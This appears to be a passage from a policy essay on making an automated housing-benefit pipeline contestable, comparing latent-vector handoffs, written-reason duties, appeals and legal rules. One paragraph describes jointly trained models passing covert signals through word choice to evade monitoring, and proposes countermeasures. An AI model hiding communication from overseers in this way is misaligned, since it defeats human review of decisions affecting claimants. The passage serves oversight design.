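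The office's procedures can also discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with automated advice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on whether people qualify for benefits. A civil society worker worried that caseworkers who depart from its advice might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If only disagreement takes extra work, a busy caseworker has a reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies including requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, keeping workloads manageable and auditing a sample of agreements.

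Giving reviewers more independence can make decisions more or less fair. According to studies that Lee and colleagues summarize, child welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap in the algorithm's screening recommendations from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges imposed harsher bail conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The housing office therefore needs to check both the pipeline's decisions and its reviewers' decisions for bias.

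### Who appeals

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process. This would add to the audits and other system-wide measures on which most American proposals concentrate. They classify such rights by whether they consist of precise rules or open standards, and by whether they guarantee a procedure or something more substantive. The housing office could adopt any of these:

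| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A caseworker who has not seen the score decides within 30 days | The claimant has a fair chance to challenge the refusal |
| Substantive right | The office pays anyone who proves the listed conditions | The office reverses unreasonable refusals |

Precise rules seem safer than an open standard when nobody has stated a reason. Under an open standard, the office could say that inviting the claimant to write in was a fair chance, even though the claimant wouldn't know what to write about. Either rule in the table would work without anyone finding out what raised the score.

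According to an essay in Psyche, individual appeals can increase the number of errors if most of the people who appeal are well-off and received the correct decision. Suppose that in the vendor's test, the 300 refusals that went against the caseworkers' judgment were wrong and the other 800 were right. If 200 people appealed, of whom only 20 were wrongly refused, and reviewers decided 80% of claims correctly, the reviewers would fix 16 wrong refusals but reverse 36 correct ones, adding 20 errors. If the same reviewers reread all 1,100 refused files, they would fix 240 wrong refusals and reverse 160 correct ones, leaving 80 fewer errors.

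A letter that reads only "criteria not met" probably makes this selection worse, because it gives people with good cases no sign that they have one. Confident or well-advised claimants may appeal anyway. The office could avoid the problem by reviewing every refusal without waiting for an appeal. At 45 minutes a file, this would take the 825 hours calculated earlier.

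## Requiring a written reason before the decision takes effect

Reviewing every refusal corrects the pipeline's mistakes after it has made them. A legislature could instead require a written reason first and make the outcome depend on it. The last stage, which decides the outcome, would be allowed to receive only a written statement of facts and rules, along with the evidence it cites.

The last stage must base its decision only on the written statement and the passages cited from the claimant's file. The housing pipeline breaks this rule because it refuses a claim whenever B(A(x)) > 0.65, where x is the whole file, and the vector A(x) can carry anything in it. The duty can be tested, since two claimants with identical statements and cited passages must get the same decision, however much the rest of their files differ.

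The last stage therefore can't receive a score, a vector, a cache or a reference number that would let it look up the file. The evidence has to be only the cited passage, because a full landlord's letter also contains names and addresses that could influence a model. The statement can't include a recommendation either, because if model A could write "refuse", the last stage might simply follow that recommendation.

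If the last stage is a language model, the duty to give a written reason guarantees only that everything this stage received about the claimant is written down. The model might still give a stated fact more weight than the rules allow. If the last stage is a plain rule, the stated fact and the rule together are both the ground for the decision and its immediate cause.

European law already requires public bodies to give reasons, but not in this form. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* found that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps in that duty.

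### The housing claim under the duty

In the redesigned pipeline, model A reads the file and lists, for each condition of the scheme, the relevant fact and the passage that supports it. Model B receives only this list and the passages, and checks that each passage supports its fact. Stage C compares the confirmed facts with the conditions and proposes a refusal only if the claimant fails one. No stage calculates a risk score.

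If the scheme has no condition about moving, four house moves can't lead to a refusal by themselves. Suppose, however, that the scheme requires a year's residence in the city and that the claimant's papers leave a gap. The office would send this letter:

> We plan to refuse your claim on April 20, for one reason. Condition 4 of the scheme requires you to have lived in the city for the twelve months before your claim on March 1. Your file shows where you lived in ten of those months, but not in October or November. We rely on your tenancy agreement for 12 Mill Road, which ends on September 30, and the agreement for your present home, which begins on December 1. If you lived in the city in October and November, please send us anything that shows it, such as a letter from your landlord, by April 13. A caseworker will read it before we decide. We attach every fact about you that our system used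 to reach this proposal.

The landlord who sold the building had let the claimant stay until the end of November, and a letter confirming this would now settle the matter. A claimant told only "criteria not met" would have had no reason to send it. With a written reason, the claimant could also see if the scanning software had misread the date on the first agreement.

### Arrangements that fall short

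Some designs produce words but still make the decision with vectors, and the simplest of these adds a reason at the end. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which four copies of one model work in a chain, passing caches to each other, and only the last copy writes anything. One of the baselines in *HyLaT* (2026) similarly uses vectors until the final round, which adds text to the vector. Such a system could end with a fluent paragraph about the refusal, but that paragraph would result from the decision rather than be the basis for it.

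According to Liu, the field has settled on words for final answers and justifications, and on latent handoffs between agents. Requiring a written reason before the decision takes effect would reverse this, since the words would have to come before the last stage. Translating the agents' internal steps for inspection would not be enough. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) includes a "debug mode" that converts these steps into readable text. This helps a developer find errors, but the next agent still works from the cache.

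Fixed reason codes are also inadequate. For example, "Insufficient evidence of residence" identifies a condition but not which months are missing. If the last stage received only the code, whatever chose the code would already have decided the claim.

A vendor might instead replace model B with an interpretable model, such as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and publish all the weights. Anyone could then recompute the 0.71 by hand, but the inputs would still have no known meaning.

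### How much better latent handoffs perform

The duty rules out a latent handoff into the last stage, so its cost depends partly on how far such handoffs outperform text.

Zou and colleagues built LatentMAS, in which copies of a model take roles such as planner, critic and solver. Each copy runs a series of internal steps, feeding its last hidden state back into itself instead of choosing a word, and then passes on its cache. Only the last copy writes text. Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with agents that had the same roles but exchanged text.

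*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache and merge it into another's. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) took a weighted average of the two caches, which needs no training but works only if they have the same dimensions. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) sent only the parts of the sender's internal state relevant to the receiver's question.

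| Source | Models (parameters) | Tasks | Accuracy against text, in points | Speed against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Nine tests of mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and coding | +2.8 and +4.6 on average, for two team structures | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.6 billion, advised by models of 0.5 to 4 billion | Four multiple-choice tests | +3.1 to +5.4 | 1.5 to 14.4 times as fast |
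| Khare | 0.6 to 8 billion | Four multiple-choice tests | −2.1 to +4.9, at the best mix for each pair | Up to 12.2 times as fast to the first token |
| Rossi and colleagues | Up to 14 billion | Questions that need several Wikipedia pages | +7.3 to +20.7 | 1.3 to 8 times as fast |

None of these tasks is a decision about benefits or hiring. The models are also small by current standards. Liu warns against ranking methods across papers, because the papers use different models, hardware and definitions of speed. The closest task to judging a person's circumstances is probably MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where LatentMAS beat text by only 0.3 to 1.0 points when the agents worked in sequence.

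Results varied widely around the averages. With the agents in sequence, LatentMAS lost 1.6 points on school mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model and gained 5.4 on a coding test with a 14-billion-parameter one. Its gain of 3.4 points on a mathematics competition is about one problem in 30. Zhang and Emu also ran LatentMAS and compared it with sending no message. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell by 0.63 points with the smaller of their two models and did not change with the larger.

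The text systems were often weak baselines. Fu and colleagues trained their converter on 500,000 examples but only prompted the models to write messages, and Khare's adviser wrote a one-sentence hint. Even so, text beat the blended caches on all four tests, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, when a 4-billion-parameter model advised an 8-billion-parameter one. However, the receiving models in both experiments also saw the question, whereas the last stage under the duty would not see the file.

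Rossi and colleagues' experiment is closer to the duty to write a reason first, and its results are the least favorable to that duty. Three agents read different Wikipedia pages, and a fourth, which had seen none of them, answered questions such as how high the highest points of the five largest U.S. states are. With Qwen 3 8B, the fourth agent got 40.7% of the answers right when it worked from the other agents' written reports and 55.3% when it worked from selected parts of their internal state. The reports contained 89.5% of the necessary evidence, and the selected state contained 95.8%. An answer counted as right only if every part was right, so one omission could make it wrong.

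The same experiment suggests a way to reduce the loss. Rossi and colleagues' method works largely by picking out the parts of the source that the receiver needs. They point out that these parts could be sent as ordinary tokens, in effect as quotations, and that only the internal steps have no words. Their reported runs sent vectors, so they didn't measure how much accuracy quotations would preserve. Still, their result is a good reason to pass on the cited passages with the statement instead of relying on a summary.

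Speed matters little to the housing office. In Rossi and colleagues' tests, writing three reports with the 8-billion-parameter model took a median of 73 seconds on one chip. At that rate, statements for 10,000 claims would take about 203 hours and cost roughly $600 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. A lender at a shop checkout can't wait 73 seconds, but it could use a much shorter statement. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a model took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, compared with 0.09 seconds to merge the caches.

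Staff time would probably cost the office more. If it sends 1,000 proposed refusals a year, 400 people reply and each reply takes a caseworker half an hour, the work comes to 200 hours. The office would also have to write out the scheme's conditions precisely enough for stage C to apply them.

### Objections to the duty

**Lost accuracy harms applicants too.** Suppose again that the pipeline wrongly refused 300 people in the vendor's test, and that one using text would wrongly refuse 400. If nobody can correct a refusal that reads "criteria not met", the text pipeline leaves fewer people wrongly refused only if more than 100 of those 400 use their letters to get the decision corrected. That seems achievable when the letter identifies the missing months, but people who don't open or can't answer official letters would be worse off.

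The objection is weaker when a scheme lists its conditions. If the extra information in a vector concerns a condition, such as where the claimant lived in October, model A can write it down. If it concerns something else, such as frequent moving, the office has no right to use it, even if it predicts the caseworkers' decisions well.

Lending differs from benefits because the lender is predicting whether someone will repay, and no statute lists the facts that count. If the written reason omits useful patterns, the lender could refuse people who would have repaid. The case for requiring a written reason before the decision takes effect is therefore stronger for benefits than for credit.

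**Written reasons may be formulaic.** An office that sends thousands of letters will use standard sentences, and model A may learn a few that nearly always pass. Standard wording does no harm if it includes the claimant's own facts. "Your file shows where you lived in ten of those months" could be a template, but the number and the cited agreements come from one claimant's file. To test for empty reasons, the office could remove names and claim dates from one letter and ten files, then ask a caseworker which file the letter belongs to. If the caseworker can't tell, the reason probably isn't specific to the claimant.

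A written reason can omit what mattered to its writer. Model A still reads the whole file, including the house moves, and it might check the dates month by month when someone has moved often but miss the same gap in other files. Every letter would be true and every ground valid, but frequent movers would be refused more often. The official who disliked a claimant and searched the file for a late form did much the same.

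The duty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The moves can no longer raise a score directly, but they can still affect which facts the statement includes. If every claim needed an entry for every condition, some omissions would show up as blanks. An expert could also change the number of moves in a file, rerun model A, and check whether anything else in the statement changes. Using the old risk score to choose which files get a closer look would bring the problem back.

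Wording can carry hidden information as well. The risks Reid and colleagues list for multi-agent systems include covert signals that evade monitoring and communication that drifts beyond what people can read. If a vendor trained models A and B together to copy past decisions, model A might learn to write "resided" for some claimants and "lived" for others, and model B might learn to respond to the difference. Training the models separately would reduce this risk. The office could also use simple software to put each statement into fixed wording before model B receives it.

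An office that runs the whole pipeline could adopt these measures without new legislation. If several suppliers share the work, their contracts would have to forbid them from passing anything else to the last stage.

### Banning systems that nobody can explain

A simpler policy is to keep systems whose decisions can't be explained out of such cases. France has partly adopted this policy. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. Challengers had argued that an authority using self-learning systems could not know which rules it had applied.

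The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must set the rules and criteria in advance, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The authority can't rely on the algorithm alone to decide an appeal. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization, reports that French law also requires the authority to state in any decision made with an algorithm that it used one, and to release the algorithm's rules on request.

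The Council also held that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision.

Like the EU ruling on airline passengers, the ban on self-revising systems doesn't clearly cover the housing pipeline. But the office could not explain in detail how the pipeline handled this claim, and neither the office nor the vendor defined any criterion about moving. If a letter in the file mentioned an illness, the file would also contain health data. Basing a refusal solely on the pipeline would probably be unlawful.

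Such a rule protects people who never appeal, because it stops the system before the system refuses anyone. It is also easier to enforce than a duty that depends on what each stage receives. But like Article 22 of the GDPR, the Council's conditions apply only when the algorithm decides alone. A wider ban would close that gap, but it would also exclude opaque systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they replace.

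### Testing the system instead of explaining each decision

Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that a government can meet the legal requirement to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They also expect technical advances to make machine learning easier to explain, and think algorithms could make government more accurate, more efficient and perhaps more legitimate. An office that took this approach would publish how it built the pipeline, test it on past claims and audit the results, but would not work out a separate reason for each claimant.

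The alternative to an algorithm is often a fallible official. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* describes well-documented errors and biases in human thinking and group decisions, some of which have led to tragedies. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 50 people in every thousand and a tested pipeline wrongly refuses 30, requiring individual reasons could return decisions to caseworkers and leave 20 more people in every thousand without help. Audits can also reveal patterns that no single claimant could see.

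This argument is good where nobody has an individual case to answer, as when a city uses a model to choose which restaurants to inspect first. It is weaker for the housing claim. An account of the pipeline's purpose and design would be the same for every claimant, like the vendor's accuracy figures, and wouldn't tell this claimant that the file lacks proof of residence for two months. *K.W. v. Armstrong* suggests that American due process requires more than this once someone is entitled to a benefit.

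Testing and individual reasons are compatible, however, and the redesigned pipeline would need testing too, because model A could misread files or overlook gaps.

### Letting the decision fall

A legislature could also let the office choose its technology but penalize it for being unable to explain a decision. Under a default rule, once a person challenged a decision, the office would have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to give a faithful reason. The reason would have to pass the change test, with the stated facts altered one at a time or together. If the office failed, it could no longer rely on the decision.

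If the office gives no written reason, the mildest rule would let the refusal lapse and have a caseworker decide the claim again, much as happens after a remand under *Chenery*. A stronger rule would make the office prove that the claimant fails one of the scheme's conditions. The strongest would grant the claim outright.

Granting every unexplained claim goes too far. On the earlier figures, 800 of the pipeline's 1,100 refusals were correct, and the office would have to pay those 800 claimants if they challenged. Temporary payments until a caseworker decides would be fairer to claimants who might otherwise lose their homes. An employer can't give one job to every rejected applicant, so shifting the burden of proof suits hiring better. In discrimination claims, the claimant should still have to show a disparity, as in *Danfoss*, and not just that the decision was opaque.

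The default rule puts the risk on the office, which chose the pipeline and could have kept the means to rerun it. An office that expected to lose unexplained cases would have a strong incentive to keep its old models or write reasons first. But the rule helps only people who challenge a decision, and it tempts the office to search for a reason that passes the test and ignore a more embarrassing one. The claimant's expert therefore needs access to the pipeline as well.

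### What each duty gives a challenger

A person challenging a decision needs notice of what they must answer, a way to correct mistakes, a ground that a court can review for legality and, in some cases, proof of bias.

| Duty | Notice | Error correction | Legality review | Proof of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | None until someone tests them | Good if the pipeline still runs | Weak, because records can show causes without a ground | Good if they cover many people |
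| Generate a reason afterwards | Fast, but possibly false | A lead to check by rerunning | Weak, because the office didn't decide on it | May suggest a proxy to test |
| Have a person decide afresh | Good if the office states the issues first | Good if the reviewer can't see the score | Good for the new decision only | Weak, because the pipeline's pattern remains |
| Write the reason first | Good, and before any harm | Good for stated facts, poor for omitted ones | Good | Weak without records of many claims |
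| Default against the decider | None by itself | Can reverse a result without finding the error | Removes decisions that have no faithful reason | Can shift the burden where there is a disparity |

Only a prior written reason gives every claimant notice before a refusal takes effect, but it does little to help them prove bias. If an office wrote a sound reason for each refusal and then deleted the files of everyone it accepted, each frequent mover refused for lacking proof of residence for two months would receive a letter correctly stating why. Nobody could find out that people who seldom move had the same gaps and got the benefit anyway.
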